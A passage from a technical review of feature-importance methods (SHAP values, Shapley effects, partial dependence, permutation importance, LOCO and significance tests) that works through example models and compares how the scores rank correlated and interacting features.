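This took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than computing values row by row. Step 3 draws the hidden values from the marginal distribution, although SAGE is defined with the conditional one. Shapley effects usually take more computation, because estimating the variance of an average requires one round of sampling inside another.

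### SHAP values and effect curves

In an additive model, learning Xⱼ changes the marginal expected prediction by the same amount whatever else is known. This amount is the SHAP value, and it equals the height of the centred PD curve at xⱼ. A SHAP dependence plot, which shows each row's SHAP value against its value of the feature, therefore traces this curve exactly. The mean squared SHAP value equals the curve's variance, even if the features are correlated.

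Averaging absolute values instead of squares can change the ranking in an additive model. Consider

f = 0.8·(X₁² − 1) + X₂,

with independent standard normal features. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.77 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂, but mean squared SHAP is 1.28 for X₁ and 1 for X₂. Squaring gives more weight to the few rows where X₁ is extreme and its effect is large. *φ-Table* (2025) uses functions of this form to show that SHAP and regression coefficients can disagree. A straight line fitted to f has a slope of zero in X₁, because the U-shaped effect has no overall direction.

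Interactions make the points in a dependence plot scatter. With independent features, a SHAP value is the sum of the feature's main effect, half of every two-feature interaction that involves it, a third of every three-feature interaction that involves it, and so on. Herren and colleagues and *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) both describe SHAP this way. The interactions average to zero at each value of Xⱼ, so the points there still average to the PD curve. In Model A, the points for X₂ form a bow tie around a flat line. They meet at zero when X₂ = 0 and have a standard deviation of 2 when X₂ = 2.

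Dependence between the features shifts this average away from the PD curve. For f = X₁·X₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the marginal SHAP value of X₁ is ½(x₁x₂ − ρ). The average height of the points at X₁ = x is therefore ½ρ(x² − 1), whereas the PD curve is flat. The ALE curve is the same U-shaped curve as the average, because the average slope near X₁ = z is ρz, which integrates to ½ρx² before centring.

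### Model A: how much interactions count

With independent features, the main variance-based scores differ only in how much of each interaction's variance they assign to a feature:

| Score | Main effect | Two-feature interaction | Three-feature interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index (PD variance) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total index | 1 | 1 | 1 |

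The quarter and the ninth arise because SHAP divides the interaction before squaring it. Shapley effects instead divide the variance itself, by a rule that Owen and Prieur (2016) state in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. When features are independent, a Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order and total indices.

In Model A, where f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, the SHAP value of X₁ is x₁. SHAP splits the interaction term equally between X₂ and X₃, so each has the SHAP value x₂·x₃.

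| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 2 | 2 |

X₁ is first, tied or last depending on the score. Its position differs between the first two rows, even though both summarise the same SHAP values, because absolute values give less weight to large products than squares do. The product of two normal variables is often close to zero and occasionally very large, so this weighting matters. PD variance also puts X₁ first, and permutation importance puts it last.

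The mean squared SHAP values add up to 3, but the output variance is 5. The difference of 2 arises because the SHAP values of X₂ and X₃ are positively correlated, which increases the variance of their sum. Shapley effects include this difference. A feature's Shapley effect is the covariance between its SHAP value and the prediction, provided the SHAP values come from conditional sampling or the features are independent. An analyst who already has such SHAP values can therefore compute Shapley effects without running the model again.

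Kumar and colleagues object to the equal split of products. In a row of Model A with X₂ = 3 and X₃ = 0.1, both features get 0.3. Yet raising X₂ by 1 would increase the prediction by only 0.2, and raising X₃ by 1 would increase it by 6. The split makes more sense as a comparison of the row with the average, since setting either feature to its average of zero would remove the whole product. SHAP makes that comparison and does not predict the effect of a small change.

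Another objection is that Shapley values can assign importance to features that a prediction does not need. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of values that guarantees the prediction, and proves that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. For example, suppose a model predicts 1 if at least one of two fair coin flips is 1. In a row with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, X₁ alone guarantees the prediction, so X₂ is irrelevant, but X₂ still has a SHAP value of −0.125 because someone who learned it first would lower their estimate from 0.75 to 0.5. SHAP values measure such changes in expectation, so they suit an analyst who wants to know what the features reveal, but not one who wants the shortest sufficient reason for the prediction.

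### Model B: credit for a feature the model ignores

Model B is f = X₁ + 0·X₂ + 0.5·X₃, with a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂. With marginal sampling, learning X₂ never changes the expected prediction, so the SHAP value of X₂ is zero. With conditional sampling, learning X₂ before X₁ changes the expected value of X₁ from 0 to 0.9·x₂, but learning it after X₁ does not change the expected prediction. The SHAP value of X₂ is the average of these two contributions, 0.45·x₂, and the SHAP value of X₁ is x₁ − 0.45·x₂.

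| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared SHAP, marginal | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared SHAP, conditional | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shapley effect | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

X₂, which the model does not use, scores almost as high as X₃ in the second row and higher in the third. For any correlation ρ, Zhu and Apley derive conditional SHAP scores of 1 − 3ρ²/4 for X₁ and ρ²/4 for X₂, and Owen and Prieur derive Shapley effects of 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2. As ρ approaches 1, the SHAP scores of all three features approach 0.25, although the coefficient of X₁ is twice that of X₃. The Shapley effects of X₁ and X₂ approach one half each. At every correlation, these effects equal the scores that Disentangled Feature Importance gives in this model.

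Marginal sampling avoids this sharing but brings back extrapolation, and the damage depends on the shape of the model's errors. For the slightly wrong model g, which adds a small term in (X₁ − X₂)², mean squared marginal SHAP is 1.05 for X₁, 0.05 for X₂ and 0.25 for X₃. These scores are close to correct, although permutation importance and PD both ranked X₂ above X₃. The extra term inflates the PD curves of X₁ and X₂ by similar amounts, and the calculation for each feature subtracts one from the other, so most of the error cancels. An error that is positive in one empty corner and negative in the opposite one would instead move credit from one feature to the other. Errors of this kind could explain why the SHAP scores of neural networks were unstable in Zhu and Apley's test.

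### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that a feature the model does not use should get no credit. Its example is f = X₁, where X₂ is always an exact copy of X₁. With conditional sampling, each feature gets half the credit. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the payoff v, not the model f, and knowing X₂ changes the expected prediction, which determines v.

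Their argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they are, as in an experiment. The other inputs then keep their usual joint distribution, as they do in marginal sampling. On this view, the marginal averages in KernelSHAP are the right quantity, not a poor approximation to conditional averages, and it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages better.

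Kumar and colleagues reply that such experiments can be meaningless. Suppose a dataset contains X₁, X₂ and their product as a third column. Setting the first two while drawing the third from another row produces an input that cannot exist, and the model was never trained on such inputs. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2020 by building models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

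Kumar and colleagues also criticize conditional sampling because its results depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the model f = A·B, where A and B are independent with mean zero, each feature gets half of every prediction. If the analyst adds a column C that is an exact copy of B, the predictions stay the same, but A's share rises to two thirds, while B and C get one sixth each. If B were a protected characteristic such as sex, an auditor could reduce its apparent importance to a third of its original value by including a copy.

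Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and support each with an experiment.

The first experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict loan default. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and up to ten were set to their averages in that order. Ranking by marginal SHAP values reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its mean. The experiment still shows why a rejected applicant would want the marginal version, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot affect the bank's decision.

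In the second, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Marginal SHAP also found more of them than it had with the lasso when the researchers used an elastic net, which spreads coefficients over correlated features. An analyst can therefore share credit among correlated features by changing the model instead of the score.

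Crediting a feature that a model doesn't use can also reveal that the model uses proxies for it. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with the features that were. The same method could show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simple correlations could show this too.

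Owen and Prieur argue more generally for sharing importance between dependent features. In one of their examples, f = 1,000,000·X₁ + X₂, and X₁ is always a million times X₂. The two features have equal Shapley effects because either one alone determines f, even though the coefficients suggest that only X₁ matters. Shapley effects also remain well defined when some combinations of feature values cannot occur, as in Owen and Prieur's example of sea turtle weight, where one feature records whether a turtle is male and another whether it is carrying eggs. Shapley effects are never negative, whereas some older ways of dividing variance among dependent features can give a useful feature a negative score and so rank it below a useless feature with a score of zero.

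Because Shapley effects must sum to the output variance, they can understate a feature's importance. Zhu and Apley consider f = X₁ + X₂ with a strong negative correlation. At −0.9 the two features nearly cancel, so the output variance is only 0.2 and each Shapley effect is 0.1. Yet each feature has a variance of 1, which would matter if someone later controlled them separately. Reyero Lobo and colleagues raise the opposite objection for scientific discovery, that an irrelevant feature can score well. They also report Verdinelli and Wasserman's criticism that a Shapley value corresponds to nothing tangible because it is a weighted average over many feature sets.

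Splitting credit among similar features can even hide an important one. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) compares Shapley values with scores for leaving one feature out or keeping only one in. A feature's leave-one-out score falls near zero if it has one close substitute, while its Shapley value approaches zero only if it has many. Ten identical features, for example, each get a tenth of the credit. The Shapley value is also small for a feature that is useful only in combination with all the others, although leaving that feature out would reveal its importance.

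One way to divide credit less evenly is to use causal knowledge. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂ in Model B, dividing the variance this way gives X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 0. If X₂ causes X₁, the scores are 0.19 for X₁ and 0.81 for X₂. Kumar and colleagues regard such sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues the opposite, that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

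Researchers have also recently sought a compromise between marginal and conditional sampling. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) separates the model into main effects and interactions, allowing for dependent features, then splits each interaction equally among its features. With independent features, this gives ordinary SHAP values. In an additive model with correlated features, each feature gets credit only for its own term, so an unused feature like X₂ in Model B gets none. Ferrere and colleagues compared rankings from such a decomposition with SHAP-based rankings on five datasets and found average rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

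Scores can agree closely on average but still differ where features are strongly dependent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores. For a SHAP ranking, these include the sampling method and the rows used to fill in missing values. For a global ranking, they also include the rule for averaging scores.

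## What a score of zero means and how certain a score is

Analysts often use importance scores to decide which features to discard. A score of zero can mean that the fitted model ignores the feature, that the feature predicts nothing by itself, or that it adds no predictive information beyond the other features. Only the last of these makes it safe to drop the feature and refit the model. Estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst has to judge whether a small score could be due to chance.

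### Three claims about a feature

The models from earlier sections show how the claims come apart:

| Feature | Does the model use it? | Does it predict the outcome alone? | Does it add to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ in Model B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X₂ in Model B | No | Yes | No |
| X₂ in the slightly wrong model g | Yes | Yes | No |
| X₂ in Model A with coin flips | Yes | No | Yes |

Model B is f = X₁ + 0·X₂ + 0.5·X₃, where X₂ predicts the outcome only through its correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Model g adds a small term in (X₁ − X₂)². The last row uses Model A, f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, with independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or 1. The product X₂·X₃ is then equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever X₂ is, so X₂ helps predict the outcome only in combination with X₃.

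*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, or whether one measurement is necessary for the best possible prediction. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components* (*DEDACT*, 2021) separates both questions from questions about the mechanisms inside the model. It classes permutation importance as a measure of those mechanisms and conditional permutation importance as a measure of associations in the data.

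LOCI ("leave one covariate in") measures how much a model trained on a single feature reduces the loss compared with a constant prediction. Under squared error, it estimates the first-order index. The next table shows what a positive score establishes, leaving aside chance variation.

| Positive score | What it shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The model uses the feature | Nothing further |
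| LOCI | The feature predicts the outcome alone | The best possible one-feature model |
| LOCO | The feature adds to all the others | The best possible models with and without it |
| Conditional permutation importance | The feature adds to all the others | Correct replacement values |
| SAGE with conditional sampling | The feature predicts alone or adds to some set of others | The best possible model |

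A feature that adds nothing has an expected conditional permutation importance of zero in any model, even a poor one. Here, adding nothing means that among rows with the same other features, the feature's value is unrelated to the outcome. A plausible replacement value is also unrelated to the outcome and follows the same distribution. The altered rows are therefore statistically indistinguishable from the originals, and any model has the same expected loss on both. This is why X₂ scored exactly zero in model g.

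A score of zero is weaker evidence than a positive score. In one of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the mean of the outcome is X₂, and X₁ affects only how widely the outcome varies around that mean. The best prediction under squared error is X₂, so the ideal model ignores X₁, and every score in the table is zero for X₁. Yet knowing X₁ would help someone judge how far off the prediction was likely to be. Cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, avoids this problem in classification because the ideal model must predict every class probability correctly.

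### The dispute over permutation importance

Ewald and colleagues link permutation importance to a feature's association with the outcome, ignoring the other features, and conclude that it cannot show whether the feature adds information beyond the others. A positive score shows that a feature predicts the outcome on its own only if the feature is independent of the others among rows with the same outcome, which is a strong condition.

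Their counterexample is the model f = X₁ − X₂, where X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and the outcome is unrelated to both. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. If the outcome and X₁ both have a variance of 1, shuffling X₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so X₁ gets an importance score of 2 even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that permutation importance tests whether a feature adds information to the others, because training has already filtered out redundant features. If the model equals the conditional mean, which is the best prediction under squared error, the score is the mean squared change in prediction when the feature is permuted. This is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The conditional mean depends on a feature only if the feature adds information to the others, so a score of zero means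 that it adds none.

They also point out that the two readings of a zero score coincide under Ewald and colleagues' conditions, which require the feature to be independent of the others, both overall and among rows with the same outcome. Under these conditions, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome also adds nothing to a prediction made from the others. When the two readings differ, the ideal score depends on whether the feature adds to that prediction. X₂ in Model B scores zero even though it predicts the outcome alone, and X₂ in the coin-flip version of Model A scores 8 even though it does not.

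The argument assumes that the noise is independent of the features, which rules out the example where X₁ affects only the spread. It also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out the copied feature. For a fitted model, it further assumes that the model's dependence on useless features fades as the data grow.

Even under these assumptions, the data determine the best prediction only for combinations of feature values that occur. Suppose that neither sex nor pregnancy is related to an outcome with mean zero, and that a model predicts 0 for everyone except pregnant men, for whom it predicts 100. The model is ideal on all real rows, and neither feature is an exact function of the other. Shuffling pregnancy would still create rows with pregnant men and so give pregnancy a large score.

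A simulation by Ewald and colleagues supports both sides. The outcome was X₄ + X₅ + X₄·X₅ plus slight noise. X₄ was a noisy copy of X₃, while X₁ and its almost exact copy X₂ were irrelevant. They trained a random forest and a linear model with interactions on 7,000 rows. X₃ predicts the outcome well by itself, but permutation importance missed it, presumably because both models relied on X₄ instead. This is the filtering that Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe.

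The linear model, however, contained the term 0.36·X₁ − 0.36·X₂. In the unshuffled data the two parts cancel almost exactly, and the model explained 99.7 percent of the variance on test data. Shuffling X₁ breaks this cancellation, and the term alone adds about 0.26 to the squared error, 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103. X₁ and X₂ therefore appeared relevant under permutation importance.

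Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right about the target quantity under their assumptions, and their experiments mostly support them. Ewald and colleagues' warning applies to the model an analyst has. If an accurate model gives a feature a permutation score of zero, the feature probably adds little. A positive score for a correlated feature is harder to interpret, and the analyst should check it with a conditional score.

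### Axioms for zero importance

Reyero Lobo and colleagues turn their position into a "minimal axiom": importance is zero if and only if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman had already proposed three axioms of their own:

- **Functional dependence.** Importance is zero if and only if the best prediction does not depend on the feature.
- **Freedom from correlation.** Importance may depend on how the feature is distributed and on how the other features are distributed, but not on the relationship between the two.
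- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, importance is the squared coefficient.

If the noise is independent of the features, functional dependence and the minimal axiom are equivalent. They conflict when X₁ affects only the spread of the outcome. The best prediction then does not depend on X₁, so functional dependence requires a score of zero, but the minimal axiom requires a positive score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that scores based on a prediction model cannot detect such features. They still prefer the minimal axiom because statisticians have developed many tests of whether a feature adds information, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of none designed for functional dependence.

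The minimal axiom determines only which features score zero. In Model B, it allows X₁ to score 0.19, 1 or any other positive number. Verdinelli and Wasserman's other axioms fix the score at 1 regardless of the correlation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not want to require this in general, because some analysts have good reason to discount information that features share.

LOCO, conditional permutation importance and ordinary permutation importance satisfy the minimal axiom under its assumptions. LOCI and SAGE with conditional sampling violate it, because they give X₂ in Model B a positive score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also list the marginal SAGE value function, which measures how far the loss falls when the PD curve of one feature replaces a constant prediction. Model A is a counterexample, because the PD curve for X₂ is flat and the score is therefore zero, although adding X₂ to the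 other features improves prediction a great deal. The PD score violates the axiom for the same reason.

### Why scores and curves are not causal by themselves

A feature can add information about an outcome without causing it. Ewald and colleagues note that symptoms help to predict a disease, but treating the symptoms does not cure it. An example that Reyero Lobo and colleagues use for another purpose shows this more clearly. X₁ and the outcome are independent coin flips, and X₂ records whether they differ. Neither feature alone helps to predict the outcome, but together they reveal it exactly, so both have high conditional scores. Yet X₁ neither causes the outcome nor results from it.

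Effect curves have the same limitation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is X₂ plus noise. The ideal model is f = X₂, so the PD and ALE curves for X₁ are flat. If X₂ causes X₁, this is causally correct, because changing X₁ would not affect the outcome. But if X₁ causes X₂, raising X₁ by 1 would raise the outcome by 0.9 on average. The data look the same in both cases. In the scurvy example, citrus corresponds to X₁ and vitamin C to X₂. A model that includes vitamin C could have a flat curve for citrus, even though eating citrus prevents scurvy.

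Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie identified conditions under which a PD curve does have a causal reading. They noticed that Friedman's formula for PD matches Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x)] = E[ E[Y | Xⱼ = x, X₋ⱼ] ].

The left side is the average outcome if someone sets Xⱼ to x for everyone. The outer average on the right is over the full distribution of the other features, as in a PD curve. The two sides are equal if the other features account for every common cause of Xⱼ and the outcome, and if Xⱼ does not affect any of them. Citrus fails the second condition because it affects vitamin C, which is one of the other features. The model also has to be accurate wherever the formula evaluates it.

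An analyst cannot verify these conditions from the model's accuracy and has to justify them with an experiment or knowledge of the subject. The link that Fisher and colleagues draw between permutation importance and treatment effects relies on similar conditions.

### Shuffling, test data and refitting

Even when the analyst has chosen a score with the right meaning, its estimate varies for several reasons. Measuring each source of variation takes a different kind of repetition.

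Averaging a score over repeated shuffles reduces the noise from random shuffling. Similarly, in SAGE, the variance from sampling feature orders is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

A different test set would give the same model a different score. Permutation importance is an average of row scores, so the spread of those scores indicates how much the importance would vary between test sets. In the five-row example, the row scores for X₁ were 16, 16, 8, 8 and 32. Their average is 16 and their standard deviation is 9.8, so the standard error of the average is 9.8/√5, or 4.4. David Watson and Marvin Wright use the same idea to test conditional permutation importance, with a paired t-test on the losses of individual rows.

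**Refitting.** Neither kind of repetition shows what would happen with new training data. Christoph Molnar and colleagues therefore define a learner's PD curve and a learner's permutation importance, which are averages over the models that an algorithm would produce from different training sets. An analyst can estimate them as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the data and train a model on it.
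2. Compute the curve or score on the remaining rows.
3. Repeat k times and average the results.
4. Use the variance of the k results to calculate a confidence interval.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes intervals of this type, based on a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For a partial dependence (PD) curve, the analyst computes a separate interval at each grid point.

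The k training sets overlap, so their results resemble each other more than results from separate datasets would, and a simple interval is too narrow. A standard correction, which Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed for comparing algorithms, estimates the variance of the average as

(1/k + n_test/n_train) · S²,

where S² is the variance of the k results, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows. With ten fits on two thirds of the data, the factor is 0.6 instead of 0.1, which makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide.

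Refitting does not reveal bias that all the fits share. In Bénard and colleagues' example with products of correlated features, the forests' scores for X₁ are too low, so an interval from many refitted forests would be centred on the wrong value.

### Why simple tests fail near zero

A t-test assumes that an estimate equals the true value plus roughly normal noise, and that any bias is small compared with the noise. These assumptions can fail when the true score is zero. LOCO compares a model fitted with a feature to one fitted without it. If the feature adds nothing, the two models approach the same function as the data grow, so both each row's difference in loss and the standard error shrink towards zero. The remaining bias from fitting can then be as large as the standard error.

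Permutation importance can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the outcome is X₁ plus noise, and an analyst fits a least-squares regression on X₁ and an irrelevant X₂ that has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. If the fitted coefficient of X₂ is slightly too high, that of X₁ is usually too low, and the two errors mostly cancel on real rows. Shuffling X₂ stops them from cancelling, which tends to raise the loss. The average rise is inversely proportional to the number of rows, but so is its standard error, so their ratio stays the same as the sample grows. If the training and test sets are the same size, an analyst using a one-sided t-test at the 5 percent level will conclude that X₂ is important about a third of the time, even in very large samples.

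Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which t-tests failed in this way, especially when correlation was strong. They know of no fully valid test for permutation importance, and they use this measure to illustrate the difference between a target quantity and its estimate. The target satisfies the minimal axiom, but this does not limit how often an analyst mistakes noise for importance in a finite dataset.

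PIMP, an older heuristic, shuffles the outcome and retrains the model many times to estimate how large a feature's score can become by chance. Because shuffling the outcome breaks its link with every feature at once, PIMP compares the real data with data in which no feature predicts the outcome. It does not test whether a feature adds predictive information beyond the other features.

### Valid tests and their cost in power

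Brian Williamson and colleagues restore the usual normal approximation for LOCO by evaluating the full and reduced models on separate parts of the data. The two losses then vary independently, so the variance of their difference no longer falls to zero when the models are alike.

Testing the two models on separate rows reduces power, the chance of detecting a feature that matters. Suppose that the noise is normal with variance 1, that each model is the best possible for its features, and that removing the feature raises the expected squared error by 0.05. If both models are tested on the same 1,000 rows, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, because most of the noise affects both losses equally and cancels. If each model is tested on its own 500 rows, the standard error is about 0.09, and the feature would usually go undetected.

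Other researchers add an extra term to the variance, which also makes the test conservative. Jing Lei and colleagues originally proposed LOCO with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, which use the signs or ranks of the differences between row losses instead of a normal approximation. These tests apply to the models the analyst has fitted, and they need test rows that were not used to fit those models.

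The holdout randomization test, by Wesley Tansey and colleagues, compares a model's loss on real test rows with its losses when a feature's values are repeatedly replaced with draws conditional on the other features. If the real loss is lower than all 99 losses with replacement values, the p-value is 0.01. The test is exact in samples of any size if the replacement distribution is correct, but it requires holding back test data.

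Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, remove the need for separate test data by comparing two artificial versions of each row:

1. Predict the feature from the other features with one regression, and from the other features plus the outcome with another.
2. In every row, create a replacement value from each regression by adding a residual from a randomly chosen row.
3. Run the fitted model on both versions of each row and compare their losses with a Wilcoxon test.

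If the feature adds nothing, the outcome does not help predict it, so the regressions with and without the outcome agree, and either version is equally likely to have the lower loss. If the feature does add information, the regression with the outcome usually produces more accurate replacements, and so lower losses. Neither version contains the feature's original values, so the comparison is fair even on rows the model was trained on.

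The finite-sample guarantee holds only if the analyst knows both conditional averages exactly. For estimated regressions, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial prove that the two distributions of losses converge for a useless feature if the regressions are fitted with a penalty on large coefficients and the model is smooth enough. A further theorem, a conjecture and simulations support their claim that the test keeps its error rate in practice.

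In a simulation with 300 rows and 50 features, a gradient boosting model reached an R² of 0.91 when trained on all rows and 0.886 when some were held out for testing. Corrected tests based on LOCO and conditional permutation found few of the relevant features. LOCO with separate data exceeded its permitted error rate because its guarantee holds only in large samples. The holdout randomization test found fewer features than the methods that used all the rows. In another simulation, where a useless feature was strongly correlated with the only relevant one, Semi-knockoffs with five replacements per row had the highest power.

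If an analyst tests 50 useless features at the 5 percent level, 2.5 of them will be false discoveries on average. The analyst can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. A second version of Semi-knockoffs does this by giving each feature a score that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the feature is useless. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many useless features score above t. If 20 features score above t and one scores below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20, or 10 percent. The analyst picks the lowest t that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit.

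### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Tests on a single model do not show whether another model could do as well with different features. Researchers call the existence of such equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss is close to the best.

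Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest model reliance in this set, a range they call model class reliance. Model B can illustrate it. Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1, and that an analyst accepts every linear model with an expected squared error of at most 1.05. Permutation importance, as a difference in loss, then has these ranges:

| Feature | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
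|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 0.55 | 4.35 |
| X₂ | 0 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| X₃ | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

To two decimal places, the model 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃ gives both the lowest score for X₁ and the highest for X₂. Every acceptable model needs X₁, because the range of scores for X₁ stays above zero, but an analyst can leave out X₂, whose range includes zero. At a correlation of 0.99, however, a model could replace X₁ entirely with X₂ and still be acceptable.

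These ranges do not show how common each score is, and in practice they depend on the particular dataset. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Jon Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses both problems. It resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each sample, and combines their scores into a distribution with confidence intervals. Researchers have computed it only for simple kinds of model, because finding every good neural network, for example, is not feasible.

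### Averaging models before scoring

Analysts who use complex models can train several and average their importance scores. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that it is usually better to average the predictions first and then score the combined model. The error of a LOCO estimate is

excess loss of the reduced model − excess loss of the full model + sampling noise,

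where excess loss is how much worse a model predicts than the best possible one. Averaging scores reduces the noise but leaves the typical excess loss unchanged. Averaging predictions reduces the excess loss itself, because mistakes that differ between models partly cancel.

For B models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging the predictions multiplies the LOCO error from excess loss by

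ρ + (1 − ρ)/B.

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The formula assumes that the full and reduced models have equally large systematic errors, which averaging cannot remove. SAGE benefits in a similar way. Ordinary and conditional permutation importance should in theory gain little, because the same model appears on both sides of the comparison and its excess loss cancels.

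Paillard and colleagues tested this on three standard functions with 20 features, adding as much noise as signal. They used random forests and neural networks, repeated each experiment 100 times, and treated scores from 100,000 rows as the truth. For both LOCO and SAGE, averaging the models first gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the scores instead sometimes gave lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this. As predicted, conditional permutation importance hardly changed.

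They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted tree models used the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations. The combined model had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the separate models. Both approaches identified proteins with well-known links to body fat, such as leptin. Only the combined model gave clearly positive LOCO scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and that earlier research had linked to insulin and fat mass. Averaged scores for these two proteins had error bars that largely overlapped zero.

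A combined model can still hide disagreement among the models in it. If half of them rely on X₁ and the other half on its close substitute X₂, the combined model relies on both, and its scores do not show that either feature alone would be enough. Combining the models before computing scores is better for estimating accurately what a feature adds, but the range of scores across the separate models is more informative about whether some good model could do without the feature.

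## Rankings compared on simulated and real data

The scores for models A and B are exact, so the rankings in the table below differ only because the scores have different definitions. Model A is f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃ with independent features. Model B is f = X₁ + 0·X₂ + 0.5·X₃ with a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂. All features are standard normal.

| Score | A: X₁ | A: X₂ and X₃ | B: X₁ | B: X₂ | B: X₃ |
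|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD variance, main-effect ALE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First-order index, LOCI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average ICE variance, half of permutation importance, path-based ALE | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total index, LOCO, half of conditional permutation importance | 1 | 4 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared SHAP, marginal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
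| Mean squared SHAP, conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shapley effect, SAGE with conditional sampling | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In Model A, the ranking depends on how a score treats the interaction between X₂ and X₃. X₁ ranks first when the score excludes their product, and last when it assigns all or half of the product's variance to each of the two features. Averaging squared SHAP values assigns a quarter to each, which produces a tie. Averaging absolute SHAP values ranks X₁ first again.

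The correlation between X₁ and X₂ causes the reversals in Model B. The total index ranks X₁ below X₃ because it counts only the information X₁ adds beyond X₂. The first-order index and the Shapley effect rank X₂ above X₃, although the model doesn't use X₂, because they count the information X₂ carries about X₁.

These values apply to a correct model. Errors in a fitted model can also reverse a ranking, and a simulation by Zhu and Apley shows how much this depends on the kind of model.

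### Four features and three equally accurate models

The outcome in the simulation is

4·X₁ + 3.87·X₂² + 2.97·s(X₃) + 13.86·(X₁ − 0.5)·(X₂ − 0.5) + noise,

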